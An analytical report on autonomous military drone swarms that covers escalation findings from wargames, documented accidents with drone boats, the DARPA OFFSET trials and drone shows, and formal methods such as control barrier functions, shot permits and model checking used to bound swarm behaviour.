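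A swarm might offer fewer clues about its purpose. Thirty small drones could plausibly be conducting a survey, acting as decoys or starting a raid, so defenders could infer little from their number alone. Verbruggen bases her case for misperception on how swarms work and doesn't cite an incident in which a government misread one. Defenders could also misread a group of remotely piloted drones, so the danger isn't unique to swarms that follow local rules. Emergent coordination adds to it by making the group's movements harder to interpret.

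### What wargames have found

The most relevant wargame appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. It was set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all four had autonomous weapons. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would cause escalation at machine speed.

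A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, describes the moves in the wargame. Automation caused little trouble at first. Japan and the United States held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, and China just watched. Then China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.

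China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, including uncrewed aircraft, which China shot down. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, the first time in the game that people died. Wong recalls that it became "a different game after that". China launched a large missile attack that caused casualties in the Japanese and American fleets, and both withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

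RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa account, however, the turning points look more like misjudgements by people. The Americans didn't understand the blockade, and China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. The game is therefore stronger evidence for escalation through misreading than through a chain reaction between swarms. It was one game whose course depended on its players, and it did not test the local rules of any real swarm.

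RAND also compared mixtures of people and machines, and considered escalation less likely when people made the decisions and most of the forces were uncrewed, because people could intervene and losses were less painful. Escalation was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire. Japan and the United States mostly followed the safer pattern, but according to the Sasakawa account this left them reacting to China. A commander may therefore have to give up some initiative to lower the risk of escalation.

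#### Other games

CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about a crisis in the South China Sea, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. The game tested safety rules, including ones for how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the expert players thought the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China did not. Tom Shugart, the CNAS researcher who convened the game, argues that this would at least stop American machines from adding to the confusion. The players' conclusion fits the border example above, in which one restrained side can slow a build-up, but it rests on expert judgement, not an experiment with control software.

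A smaller RAND experiment tested fighting performance, not escalation. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players commanded American and Russian forces in company-sized battles that included robotic vehicles. They used the vehicles for armed reconnaissance, and often as bait. This suggests that commanders will take risks with machines that they wouldn't take with crews, which may make hostile encounters more frequent.

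Researchers have also run crisis games in which language models advise leaders or take their place. These games may show how an adviser's recommendations affect a crisis, but they aren't evidence about escalation through local rules because they don't test what happens when hundreds of drones react to their neighbours. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also concerns leaders' decisions, though it notes that other analysts worry about "flash wars".

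Researchers could measure *R* directly, instead of guessing it, by simulating two opposing swarms, introducing one mistaken shot and counting the engagements that follow. They could do this with existing simulation methods, varying the number of neighbours and each drone's readiness to react. Scharre, Verbruggen, Leys and RAND do not report such a test.

### Reasons for doubt

Losing a machine may create less pressure to retaliate than losing a person. Leys notes that in 2016 Iran's detention of ten American sailors caused a public outcry in the United States, while the reaction to China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone was muted. He suggests that autonomous patrols could make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous".

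Uncertainty about machines could even help governments calm a crisis. If an autonomous weapon shoots down an aircraft, its owner can say the weapon malfunctioned, and the other side can accept this as a reason not to retaliate, whether or not it is true. But Leys acknowledges that leaders may hold the owner responsible anyway, or strike back to protect their credibility.

In the RAND game, losses of uncrewed machines seemed minor at first, but the attacks on them led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. The muted reaction to a single captured drone may therefore be weak evidence of how two sides would react if they kept destroying each other's machines over a long exchange.

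Experience may also reduce some of the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that people may become less inclined to trust AI uncritically as they learn more about it. But the article is about nuclear weapons, and it says stability there ultimately depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. A swarm in a border dispute may have no comparable deterrent behind it.

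### Is there a documented case?

None of these works documents a real case in which a swarm's local rules escalated a fight. This is only weakly reassuring, because there have been few chances for it to happen. RUSI found no meaningful use of swarms in Ukraine, and recent trials have been small.

The closest parallels come from air-defence systems, which are not swarms. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile. The operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. In the branching model, an operator who approves a mistaken request in this way does nothing to lower *R*. Scharre argues that people still prevented something worse, because they could stop the system once they realised its mistake.

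The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody was killed. The F-16 and the Patriot were on the same side, and a person, not a machine, decided to fire. The incident still shows a single step of feedback, in which one weapon system's response to an aircraft looked like an attack and led the pilot to fire.

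## What has gone wrong with real swarms and fleets?

The best-known accidents with groups of uncrewed vehicles came from software faults, set-up mistakes, wind and radio interference. Nobody has publicly traced one to local rules that worked as designed and still produced a crash. Interaction between units did create problems in one large American trial programme, where drones blocked each other's routes and radios interfered with each other, but these problems mainly caused delays.

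### The US Navy's drone boats

In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show off the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software glitch, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters revealed the collision on 20 August, after obtaining videos of it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed and hitting a wave.

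The rival firms Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats. A few weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain survived and declined medical attention.

The full Reuters report, carried by TRT World, attributes both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Its source for this is one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, and the Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired the technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The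 pause doesn't establish that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company says it stands behind the product's safety.

The capsizing involved one vessel on a tow line, so coordination between units played no part. The collision is harder to judge, but the failure more likely lay in the moving boat or the people supervising it, because any boat has to avoid buoys and wrecks, which can't move out of the way. Coordination could still have contributed if the moving boat was programmed to make only half of an avoiding turn and rely on the stalled boat to make the other half. Reuters doesn't say what the moving boat had detected, or whether the two boats were coordinating at all.

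The accidents show how much can go wrong when one company builds the vehicle and another supplies the software that steers it. Swarm Forge will create many more of these pairings because it requires control software that works across several manufacturers' vehicles.

### Large trials before 2018

In 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 fixed-wing drones at once, five weeks after setting a record of 30. They flew as two groups of 25 that exchanged information by radio and performed basic leader-follower behaviour, according to the school's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight*. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes the launch, flight and landing of the 50 aircraft as a source of "numerous operational lessons learned".

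Two years later, in DARPA's Service Academies Swarm Challenge, students from the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies played aerial capture the flag with up to 25 drones on each side (Georgia Tech, *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, 2017). The Naval Academy won the three-day tournament. The teams "wildly exceeded expectations", according to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017).

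A tournament result doesn't show how many aircraft failed to launch, lost contact or came too close to one another. The flight logs would be more useful to an engineer because these games, although fought without live weapons, put two opposing swarms in the same sky, where each could react to the other's manoeuvres and feedback could arise between them.

### OFFSET and its overloaded radios

Timothy Chung, who led the 50-drone flight, later managed DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. It began in 2017 and aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last of its six field experiments, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell. Two teams had to search the town for printed markers that stood for bombs, enemy fighters and other objects. Both teams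 later published detailed accounts, which include more about failures than most military announcements do.

The Northrop Grumman team had communication problems from the start, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). The team first used ordinary Wi-Fi, but concrete buildings left large areas without a signal. It then bought radios that form a mesh network, in which vehicles relay each other's messages. With standard robotics messaging software, this network became practically unusable beyond a few tens of vehicles. The radios all shared the same frequency bands, so messages were lost when many transmitted at once. The radios then sent the lost messages again, which made the congestion worse.

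Each radio worked as its designers intended, so this was an emergent failure, though it involved messages rather than movement. If every vehicle sends a separate copy of its position to every other vehicle, 20 vehicles send 380 messages per update and 200 vehicles send 39,800. The team wrote its own protocol, in which a vehicle transmits each message once for the whole group and doesn't repeat unimportant ones. For 200 vehicles, this reduces the count to 200 messages per update, excluding relays.

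By the end of the final experiment, one operator was commanding 174 of the 274 vehicles the team had brought at once. Most of the remaining failures came from individual vehicles that couldn't locate themselves accurately or navigate. Ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly kept to the first phase of the mission, reconnaissance.

These individual failures also affected the rest of the swarm. When a vehicle couldn't finish a task, another had to take over, or the commander had to rethink the plan. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* calls this a cascade. If the location had caused the failure, such as a street with poor satellite reception, the replacement might well fail too. The paper also mentions "occasional vehicle collisions with the environment", but it gives no rate.

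### Traffic jams over the launch area

The second OFFSET team, led by Raytheon BBN, had trouble getting its drones clear of the launch area, which DARPA had deliberately kept small. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, calculated that the area the team expected to use, 37 metres by 41, would hold 206 vehicles at the minimum safety distances, fewer than the 240 planned. Even 206 was optimistic, because the minimum distance between two drones was 2 metres, while their satellite positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres.

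The swarm's central dispatcher assigned tasks and passed on each vehicle's reported position, but every drone planned its own route. If a drone couldn't find a clear route, it hovered and kept trying, restarting the search after 10 seconds and completely resetting the planner after 30. It continued until a route opened or its battery ran low. If the battery ran low, the drone was supposed to return to the exact spot where it had taken off.

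On 16 November 2021, the team placed 91 vehicles in the launch area and deployed 74, many of them more than once. Brown and Adams analysed the first hour and found 241 times when a drone was blocked for a minute or less, including 195 that lasted under 30 seconds. Very few blockages lasted longer than a minute. The operator tried to free blocked drones by moving them to a slightly different altitude or cancelling their tasks. Even short waits mattered, because a battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and hovering drained it faster than flying along a route.

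Here the drones' own rules did contribute to the problem. Each drone correctly avoided space that another occupied, but together they formed jams that nobody had programmed. The rule about returning to the same spot made the jams worse. In simulations of the site, a second wave of blockages began about 14 minutes into the mission, as drones returning with low batteries or completed tasks met over the launch area.

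The simulations also showed that counting blockages alone can mislead testers. The team varied the spacing between parked drones from 2 to 5 metres, arranged them in different patterns and launched them in one to six waves. At 2 metres, the drones had the fewest blockages but the longest total waiting time. They were so tightly packed that a blocked drone stayed blocked, whereas a drone with more room would get free, fly on and might be blocked again elsewhere.

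Waiting time fell as the spacing grew to 4 metres, but improved little more at 5. Three launch waves produced less waiting than one or six. With six, later drones were more likely to take off into the path of earlier ones coming home. The team ran 20 simulations of the 16 November mission plan, which averaged 38 blockages in the first minute, compared with 31 in the field.

### Ukraine and the trials of 2026

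There is no well-documented public case from Ukraine in which a swarm's coordination caused a crash, a duplicated strike or friendly fire. That absence is weak evidence about the danger, because most drones there have a pilot. TRT World, for example, describes Ukraine's sea drones as primarily remote-controlled. If two pilots attack the same lorry, the duplication comes from how people divided the work.

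A duplicated strike by a real swarm would also be hard to recognise. A video of two drones hitting one vehicle doesn't show whether the second strike was a mistake or a deliberate attempt to make sure the vehicle was destroyed. Only the swarm's own records would show which target each drone had been assigned, and an army at war has good reason to keep those records secret.

Public accounts of the 2026 trials mostly describe what worked. In the AUKUS tests on Salisbury Plain, at most six drones took off together, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) reports that soldiers in Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania with nearly 1,000 personnel, practised massing drones and sometimes used "tens" at a time. Those drones may have been piloted separately rather than coordinated as a swarm.

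Mediafax also relays a claim from Lockheed Martin about a September test in which defensive drones formed a barrier against an attacking swarm. The company says the formation continued to work when some of the defenders temporarily lost their connection. It's impossible to tell how reliable the formation was without knowing how many drones took part, how many lost their connection and how many attempts failed.

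### When drone shows fail

Drone shows provide much more public evidence, because they take place in front of crowds and civil investigators publish their findings. At the Vivid Sydney festival in May 2026, about a thousand drones were performing over Darling Harbour when many flew out of formation. Almost 90 fell into the water, but nobody was injured. Mejias and Roberts (2026) report in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that radio interference was blamed.

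Wind caused an even larger loss in Melbourne in July 2023, when a show over the Docklands waterfront lost more than 400 of its 500 drones. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind had exceeded the drones' limits. In Orlando in December 2024, drones collided and fell during a holiday show, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The US National Transportation Safety Board wrote in a preliminary report that the planned flight paths weren't aligned with the drones on the ground and that the operators hadn't sent out a file with the final launch settings.

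These were scripted displays, not swarms in the sense used here. Brown and Adams, contrasting such displays with OFFSET, note that the drones typically take off in alternating rows and fly well above any buildings. If one drone drifts off course, the others keep to the script, even if that means colliding with the stray drone.

Shows are therefore a test of common-cause failure, in which many units fail together for one reason. Ordinary bad luck can't explain the Sydney losses. Suppose each drone independently had a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a show, which would already be poor. A thousand drones would lose about ten on average, and the chance of losing 90 would be effectively zero. Independent faults would explain the loss of 90 only if the drones were so unreliable that about 90 fell at every show. So something must have affected many of them at once, or falling drones must have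 knocked others down.

A military swarm would be exposed to the same causes, and an enemy could create the radio interference deliberately. We can't learn from shows how drones that do react to each other would respond. They might avoid some collisions by steering around a neighbour that has lost its position, or they might follow it or swerve into one another, turning a partial failure into a larger one.

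### Comparing the causes

| Event | Reported cause | Part played by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Navy boat collision, 2025 | Software failures and human error, according to an unnamed source | None shown |
| Navy support boat capsizing, 2025 | The same | None, since the vessel was under tow |
| Melbourne show, 2023 | Wind above the drones' limits | No local rules in use |
| Orlando show, 2024 | Set-up errors | No local rules in use |
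| Sydney show, 2026 | Radio interference | No local rules in use |
| OFFSET radio network | Too many radios sharing the same bands | Main cause |
| OFFSET blocked drones | Small launch area, with each drone waiting for a clear route | Main cause |
| OFFSET failed tasks | Poor positioning and navigation | Spread the effects to other vehicles |

All five accidents resulted from shared faults, poor integration or human error, not emergent interaction. A software-loading error likewise spoiled the 2020 Golden Horde munitions test. But interaction was the main cause of two of the three OFFSET problems, and in the third it spread the effects of individual failures.

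These accidents are a good reason for anyone building a swarm to start with ordinary engineering, such as checking the settings on every vehicle, knowing the wind limit, and testing the connection between one supplier's software and another's hardware. But they don't show that emergent failures are rare. Three of the five happened in shows, where emergent coordination was impossible, and a fourth involved a boat on a tow line. That leaves only the Navy collision, and no official has publicly explained its cause.

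Both clear interaction problems came from OFFSET, which had by far the largest groups of vehicles planning their own movements. This would be expected if such problems grow with group size, but it may also reflect better reporting, since few other trials have published comparable data.

#### How much testing has there been?

Real swarms have had little flight exposure, as the British eight-drone swarm illustrates. One of its developers, Applied Intuition, has made more than 200 test flights, according to a Telegraph report relayed in the Ukrainian outlet Izvestia's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*. If all eight drones took part every time and each flight lasted 20 minutes, the swarm's 28 pairs would have accumulated about 1,900 pair-hours, meaning hours in which a given pair could have come into conflict.

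A swarm of 250 has 31,125 pairs. If every pair could meet, the swarm would need less than four minutes to accumulate the same exposure as those 200 flights. Even a flawless record in those flights would therefore provide almost no evidence about conflicts in a swarm of that size, and even less about abrupt changes in group behaviour that appear only above a critical number of units.

#### What secrecy and missing records hide

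Military accidents may also go unreported. The public learned of the Navy collision because someone gave Reuters the videos, and the explanation came from a source who wasn't authorised to speak openly. A jam or a duplicated target assignment doesn't produce such dramatic footage, and developers have little incentive to disclose one, especially if they are contractors hoping for an order.

Investigators with full access could still overlook an emergent failure. If they search for a broken part or a mistaken command, they will usually find some small error, such as a position that was a few metres out, and may record it as the cause. They need synchronised logs from every unit to establish that the units' reactions to each other turned that error into a crash. Brown and Adams could study the jams at Fort Campbell only because each drone had recorded when and where it was blocked.

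On other days at Fort Campbell, both OFFSET teams flew their swarms over the town together and shared position data. The separately developed swarms had to react to each other, as they might in a coalition or a battle. But the teams learned of the joint flights too late to adjust their logging, so the records mixed the two groups of vehicles. Brown and Adams had to leave those flights out of their analysis.

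## Can formal constraints guarantee safe behaviour?

A formal constraint is a mathematical limit, such as a minimum separation, that the control software must satisfy under stated assumptions. Engineers can enforce such a limit on each drone by checking every command before the motors carry it out. Or they can try to prove a property of the whole group, such as that two drones never attack the same target. A drone can measure its distance to a neighbour, but it can't tell whether another drone, out of radio contact, has chosen the same target, so a guarantee against duplicate attacks has to follow from the rules that all the drones run.

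Enforcing constraints works for large groups and needs little computing time, but it covers only what a unit can measure and control. A proof can cover emergent behaviour, though usually only in a very simplified swarm.

### Keeping two drones apart

A control barrier function turns a limit on position into a limit on commands. For two drones at positions *p*₁ and *p*₂ that must stay a distance *D* apart, a simple choice is

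*h* = |*p*₁ − *p*₂|² − *D*²

This is positive when the drones are farther apart than *D* and negative when they are too close. If their velocities are *v*₁ and *v*₂, *h* changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = 2 (*p*₁ − *p*₂) · (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

which is negative when they approach each other. The controller may choose only velocities that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* *h*

where *a* is a positive number set by the designer. When the drones are far apart, *h* is large and they may approach quickly. As *h* shrinks, so does the permitted rate, and at *h* = 0 they may not approach at all. If *h* starts above zero and the drones always obey the limit, *h* can't fall faster than *h*(0)e^(−*at*), which never reaches zero.

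For two drones heading straight at each other and *d* apart, the rule limits their closing speed to *a*(*d*² − *D*²)/(2*d*). The table uses a safe distance *D* of 10 metres and *a* = 0.5 per second.

| Gap (metres) | Highest permitted closing speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 12 |
| 30 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Suppose the drones are 30 metres apart and each is commanded to fly towards the other at 10 metres per second. Their closing speed would be 20 metres per second, three times the limit. The software chooses the permitted commands closest to the original ones, which slows each drone to 3.3 metres per second. The limit affects only motion along the line between the drones. If one had been commanded to fly east towards its neighbour at 10 metres per second and north at 4, its eastward speed would drop to 3.3 but its northward speed would stay the same,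 so it would begin to pass the other drone.

*The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory that relies on this function. Outside researchers upload programs to control small wheeled robots on a table at Georgia Tech. Some of these programs treat the robots as points and include no collision avoidance, and the designers also planned for users who want to cause damage. The filter changes a program's commands only when a collision threatens. In one test, ten robots swapped places with the filter running. Conditions were favourable, because an overhead camera tracked every robot, one server calculated all the commands, and the robots' top speed was 10 centimetres per second.

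### Sharing the limit without a centre

A central computer would be a weak point in a military swarm. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, show how each robot can run the filter itself. They divide each pair's limit between the two robots in proportion to how hard each can accelerate. If two drones must brake at a combined 4 metres per second squared, and their maximums are 6 and 2, the first brakes at 3 and the second at 1. As in reciprocal avoidance, the drones don't negotiate the split, but the guarantee holds only if both do their share.

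Each drone needs to know its neighbour's relative position and velocity, and the neighbour's acceleration limit. An earlier paper, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), has a version for robots that have to estimate their neighbours' limits from measurements. This could be useful in a swarm with vehicles from several manufacturers.

A drone can also ignore neighbours beyond a certain distance. The formula from Wang and colleagues puts that distance at about 42 metres for drones that fly at up to 10 metres per second and accelerate at up to 4 metres per second squared, with a safe distance of 10 metres and a typical setting. The drones' sensors must therefore reach at least that far. With 100 robots, the central calculation took 238 milliseconds on a laptop, while each robot's own calculation took 8 milliseconds.

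The drawback of local control is that robots must react earlier without central coordination. In simulations, 20 robots on a circle swapped places with those opposite them. They avoided collisions under both central and local control, but slowed down much more near one another when each ran its own filter. Eight real wheeled robots also swapped places in a confined space. *Safe certificate-based maneuvers for teams of quadrotors using differential flatness* (2017) extends the method to aircraft and reports experiments with a team of them.

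### How the guarantee can fail

The simple function assumes that a drone can adopt a new velocity at once. Suppose a building hides two drones from each other until they are 30 metres apart, closing at 20 metres per second. If each brakes at 4 metres per second squared, they need 25 metres to stop, so they end up 5 metres apart, half the safe distance. Wang and colleagues therefore use a different function:

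*h* = √(2(*α*₁ + *α*₂)(*d* − *D*)) − *c*

Here *c* is the closing speed, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the drones' maximum accelerations. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the drones can still stop in time. In this example it is 17.9 metres per second, so *h* is already below zero when the drones first detect each other. The proof applies only if *h* starts at zero or above. If *h* starts below zero, the method pushes it back towards zero, but the drones may come too close before it gets there.

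Position errors weaken the guarantee more directly. If two drones are each 2.5 metres closer to the other than their satellite positions show, a measured gap of 10 metres is really 5. Designers can add the largest likely error to the safe distance, but this spreads the swarm out more. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) instead replaces certainty with a probability of staying safe. The designer must then choose an acceptable risk for each pair of drones, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of drones.

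As with reciprocal avoidance, the limits set by many neighbours and obstacles can together rule out every command. Wang and colleagues have the robot brake as hard as it can until a permitted command exists again. They use a more cautious barrier function to make sure it always has room to stop. In one simulated encounter, this function altered the robots' commands for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the standard version. A fixed-wing aircraft can't use this remedy because, unlike a quadcopter, it can't stop and hover.

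The filter can also leave robots deadlocked. Wang and colleagues' software detects deadlock when a robot stands still although its main program is commanding it to move. It then adjusts the limits or commands so that robots give way on the same side and circle clockwise around one another. This adjustment doesn't help a robot that has no permitted command left. Livelock is still possible, because the filter doesn't take the robots' goals into account.

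Enemy drones will not help avoid a collision. The method can treat them as moving obstacles and leave the friendly drone to do all the avoiding, but it assumes that each obstacle keeps a constant velocity, which is false for an interceptor that turns to follow its target.

### Fences, target lists and caps on shots

The same reasoning applies to a geofence, a boundary that a unit may not cross. For a straight fence, *h* can be the distance to it, and the rule limits the drone's speed towards the fence to *a* times that distance. With *a* at 0.5, a drone 40 metres away may approach at up to 20 metres per second, and one 10 metres away at up to 5. The Robotarium uses a limit of this kind to keep robots on the table.

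A geofence depends more on accurate positions than keeping drones apart does. If an enemy's false satellite signal shifts every drone's apparent position 200 metres east, the gaps between the drones still appear correct, but the drones could fly 200 metres beyond the western fence while their software shows them inside it.

Target lists and caps on shots have no rate of change to control, so the software only checks whether an action would break the rule. Under a target list, a drone may fire only if it has identified an object on the list. Under a cap, it may fire only if it has shots left. Both rules are easy to enforce on one drone, but a cap on the whole swarm is harder to enforce.

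Suppose a commander approves ten attacks by a swarm of 100 drones, each with one warhead. A limit of one shot per drone would still allow 100 attacks. If the drones keep a shared count instead, a jammer that splits the network could let each half make ten attacks. A safer method is to give ten of the drones one electronic permit each before launch. Every drone is programmed to fire only if it holds a permit, which it then deletes. The total can't exceed ten, even if every radio link fails, as long as nobody can copy a permit. The disadvantage is that a permit is lost if its drone crashes.

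| Limit | Group failure it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation | Collisions | Jams, duplicated attacks, chains of fire |
| Geofence | The area over which a fight can spread | Repeated attacks inside the fence, crowding against it |
| Target list | The kinds of object attacked | Attacks on misidentified objects, several attacks on one |
| Fixed number of permits | The number of attacks | Attacks on the wrong targets, two permits used on one |

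Permits that each allow one shot are a strong protection against escalation within a swarm, because a swarm with ten permits can fire no more than ten mistaken shots. A target list protects much less, because a lorry misidentified as a listed target will pass the check. None of these limits prevents another government from misreading the swarm's movements.

### Searching every possible state

To prove a property of the group, engineers often use model checking, which automatically searches all reachable states of a mathematical model for one that breaks the property. Suppose two drones can each be searching, claiming a target or attacking it. A drone that claims the target tells the other by radio, and the property is that they never both attack it. The program starts with both drones searching. It follows every event that could happen next, then every event that could follow those, until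 it finds no new states.

If the model allows messages to get lost, the search finds a failure. Drone A claims the target, its message is lost, drone B claims the same target, and both attack. The program prints this sequence, called a counterexample, so engineers can see what to fix. The same rules would have passed if the engineers had assumed perfect radio and claims made one at a time.

The search quickly becomes too large as units are added. If each unit has 10 states, a group of *n* units has up to 10ⁿ combinations, which is a thousand for three units and ten billion for ten. A program that examined a million combinations a second would need nearly three hours for ten units and about three million years for 20. Real tools avoid examining many of these combinations, but ten states per unit is also very few. A drone on a ten-by-ten grid with four possible headings already has 400 states.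 *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites one line of work that used models close to each robot's actual software and was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

### Counting units instead of tracking them

If all the units are identical, it may not matter which of them is in which state. The model can then record only how many units are in each state, such as searching or attacking. For ten units with ten states each, this reduces ten billion combinations to 92,378. For 100 such units, it reduces 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to about four trillion, which is still a lot to search.

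A probabilistic model also describes how likely each change is. Suppose 100 robots are searching for objects, and in each step 10 per cent of them have to avoid an obstacle, while 5 per cent of the rest find an object. On average, 10 robots will then be avoiding obstacles, 4.5 will be picking up an object and 85.5 will still be searching. The designer can calculate these averages as easily for a thousand robots as for a hundred. But averages can hide a split between groups that succeed and groups that jam, as in the simulated light-seeking and warehouse robots.

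Engineers can also divide the proof into steps. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes projects that first checked each vehicle's design against its own specification, then checked the swarm's properties using only those specifications. The projects covered large swarms of simple robots and small swarms of autonomous sea vessels. This method avoids searching every detail of every vehicle at once, but the swarm proof won't cover anything the specifications leave out, such as interference between two vehicles' radios.

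### Proofs for a swarm of any size

A commander may launch 80 drones one day and 120 the next, and lose some on the way, so a proof that holds only for exactly 100 drones would cover neither swarm. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a method that can cover any number of identical robots above a small minimum.

The model represents a few robots individually, as many as the property being checked refers to. One imaginary robot stands for all the others and records which states at least one of them occupies, but not how many are in each. With ten states, there are at most 1,023 possible records, however many robots it represents. When one of these robots leaves a state, the record doesn't show whether any others remain there, so the search follows both possibilities.

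If the property holds in this model, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the failure may depend on something no real swarm could do, such as sending an endless supply of robots out of one state. Sometimes engineers can instead find a cutoff, a group size whose behaviour determines whether the property holds for all larger groups. But *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that a cutoff doesn't always exist.

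Kouvaros and Lomuscio used as their test case the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together with simple rules. A robot drives forward while it has enough neighbours in radio range. If it loses them, it turns around, and once it regains contact, it turns 90 degrees in a random direction. One property to check is that every robot will keep regaining contact, however long the swarm runs.

The robots in the model move on a finite grid whose edges join up, and they all start in the same square. Any number can share a square, so the model can represent radio contact but not crowding or collisions. A proof that "any number of robots" stay in touch can therefore mislead, because it does not show that a million real robots would fit in the space.

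#### Finding the size at which a behaviour appears

Some behaviour occurs only in groups above a certain size. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the example of a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when an eleventh joins. Whether a property holds for every group size is undecidable in general, meaning no program can answer correctly in all cases, so the two researchers ask whether there is a group size above which a property always holds.

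For the kind of swarm modelled, the procedure always finds such a threshold if one exists. It can also look for a size above which the opposite of the property holds, which could be more useful to a military buyer, who needs to know when a formation stops working. The threshold it finds may not be the smallest, so a result of 40 robots would not rule out failure at 12. The method again assumes identical robots in a finite arena, all updating at the same time.

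Later work adds randomness and time limits. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano study swarms of unknown size whose units behave partly at random. The general problem is again undecidable, and their method may fail to give an answer. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), they look for properties that must hold within a fixed time, and test the method on an algorithm that covers an area the way ants do. A military user might check whether every sufficiently large swarm has at least a 95 per cent chance of searching a valley within ten minutes.

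The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) reports that Kouvaros and Lomuscio added faulty robots to a model of the alpha algorithm to find what ratio of faulty to working robots it could tolerate, again without fixing the size of the swarm. This is closer to what a commander needs, provided that real faults resemble the modelled ones.

### Building a model from simulation data

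A formal model simple enough to check may not accurately describe a real swarm. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this problem in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* by using simulation data to fill in their formal model, then testing the same behaviour on real robots.

The task was set in a public cloakroom. Five round robots, each 25 centimetres across, wandered at random in an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers (small platforms for coats) to take to a delivery area. One safety rule barred robots from a red zone in front of the fire exit. Another allowed no more than one robot at a time in the amber zone around it. A third required that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still outside the delivery area for more than 10 seconds, so even one of the five doing so would break the rule.

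The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a more detailed one, each lasting 200 seconds. They recorded where the robots were and what they were doing, averaged the results over the trials, and sorted the probabilities into five bands to keep the model small. They then used the program PRISM to check about 55 properties, such as the chance that a robot would enter the red zone by a given time, or how often robots did useful work compared with how often they were avoiding something.

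The model built from the simple simulations broke the red-zone rule, and PRISM produced a counterexample in which a robot entered the zone at step 11. The robots also spent more time avoiding obstacles than searching, collecting or delivering, which the team saw as a possible cause of livelock. The detailed simulations and five trials with real robots broke the fire-exit rule too.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
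|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

All the methods indicated that the design was unsafe, which could persuade a developer to pay for a change, but their estimates of how unsafe it was differed. Two or more real robots were in the amber zone for four times as long as the detailed simulation predicted, though five trials are too few to measure the difference precisely.

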